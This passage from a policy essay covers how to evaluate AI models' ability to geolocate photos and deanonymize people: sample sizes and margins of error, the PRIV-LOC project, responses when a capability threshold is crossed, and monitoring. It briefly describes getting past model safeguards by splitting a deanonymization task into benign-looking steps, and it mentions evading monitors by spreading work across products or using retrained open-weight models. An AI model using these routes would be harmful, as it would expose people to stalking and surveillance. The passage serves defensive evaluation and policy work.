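| Items | Margin for one score near 50% | Margin for the difference between two models tested on separate items |
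|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

Giving both models the same items makes the comparison more precise, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Suppose that on 200 shared items, the new model gets 20 right that the old one misses, and the old one gets 10 right that the new one misses. The new model leads by five points, with a margin of error of about five points instead of the ten expected if the models were tested on different items. The lead is about as large as the margin, so it could still be due to chance.

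Several pictures from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because they may be similarly difficult. One volunteer's pictures may all come from a village and be hard, while another's may all come from a capital city and be easy. If 100 volunteers supply ten photographs each, and the correlation between pictures from the same person is 0.2, the 1,000 photographs provide only about as much information as 360 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from three percentage points to five.

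High precision is even harder to establish. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of a system's identifications are correct, a laboratory would need to see about 300 identifications with no mistakes. If the system names half the people it is given, that requires about 600 volunteers. A set of 200 is enough to detect a large improvement in geolocation, but not to show that a system is accurate enough to run unchecked on a whole platform.

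### The PRIV-LOC project

The UK government's AI Security Institute funded PRIV-LOC, a project on the privacy risks of image geolocation and how to reduce them. The project brought together the University of Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology and the campaign group Privacy International. The tests of 25 models by Grainge and colleagues were the project's technical study.

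The project's policy report, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, covers a wider range of harms than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Besides stalking and surveillance by authoritarian governments, it includes discriminatory policing, threats that disproportionately affect women, and companies profiting from inferred locations. It also warns that people may become less willing to speak or assemble freely. That harm is difficult to measure in deaths or dollars, and it can occur even if nobody identifies the people who stay silent.

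Privacy International calls for harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance, and for urgent attention to gaps in accountability when a model reveals a location. Companies now choose their own tests and may choose none, so a shared evaluation would be a practical start on risk assessment. The AI Security Institute could be well placed to run it. According to the Astra system card, the institute already tests OpenAI's models for alignment, or whether they act as their developers intend.

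### What crossing a threshold should trigger

A company should choose its thresholds and responses before it sees the results, when it has less reason to explain away a high score. For example, it might set a threshold that an agent crosses by identifying half of the volunteers who have pseudonymous accounts, at 90% precision and for less than $5 each. The company would then have to limit bulk searches, watch for accounts that profile many strangers, and show that these safeguards work before releasing the agent.

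Waiting for certainty is risky when the test is small, because a model that scores 45% on 200 volunteers could have a true score of 52%, above that threshold. OpenAI faced a similar question about cyberattacks in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model had reached that level, and released it two days later.

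OpenAI tightened its safeguards during those weeks, encrypting saved versions of the model, restricting who could use them and pausing internal work that did not comply. Such measures would be excessive for most improvements in deanonymization. But a company could likewise add safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and relax them if a larger test gives a lower score.

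Some responses would help people outside the company protect themselves. OpenAI's plan for models that reach its High cyber threshold includes contributing to defensive tools. For deanonymization, the equivalent might be a tool that warns people what a photograph reveals before they post it. A company could also warn online platforms, journalists' groups and domestic-violence charities before it releases a model, which would give people time to delete an old account or move a sensitive conversation elsewhere.

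Another possible defence is to alter the pictures. In *GeoShield*, Liu, Jia and colleagues propose adding adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image meant to mislead a model. A laboratory could include protected pictures in its evaluation to see whether the protection still works on each new model. If it stops working, people can't add new protection to copies that others have already saved.

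A developer that releases a model's weights has to decide earlier, because it can't add monitoring once people have downloaded the model. Those people can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the relevant score for deciding whether to publish the weights is that of the version without refusals.

### Requests that look harmless

Any safeguard that examines one request at a time can miss deanonymization split across several requests. Summarising someone's posts, searching for people in a profession and comparing two biographies all have ordinary uses, but together they can identify someone. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li got around a model's safeguards on the Anthropic interviews by dividing the work into tasks that each looked benign. Their own agent didn't need to divide the work, so the models were not refusing consistently even when given the whole task.

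This objection is a strong argument against relying on refusals, and a reason to distrust a 98% refusal rate measured on direct questions such as "who is this?" It is not a strong argument against measuring the ability, because an evaluation can test the complete chain of tasks and measure how often it succeeds, however innocent each step looks.

Laboratories can monitor for patterns across requests. OpenAI already has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and has tested it on cases of self-harm and violence. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse more readily for users it has flagged as high risk. A similar system might detect that one account has built profiles of 500 strangers in a week.

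Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people, because so few users are attackers. Suppose 1,000 of a product's 100 million users are deanonymizing people in bulk. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 others, including recruiters, genealogists and journalists. The company would need to review cases carefully before blocking anyone, and the monitoring itself would reduce users' privacy. Attackers could also avoid detection by splitting the work across several companies' products or using a downloaded model for the most suspicious steps.

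These workarounds take time and money, so a safeguard can help even if a determined attacker gets past it. The evaluation could measure this by giving testers the public product, letting them divide up the task, and comparing their cost per correct name with the cost when they use a version that doesn't refuse. If the safeguards raised the cost from $5 to $50, they would stop a fraudster who makes $20 per victim, but not a determined stalker.
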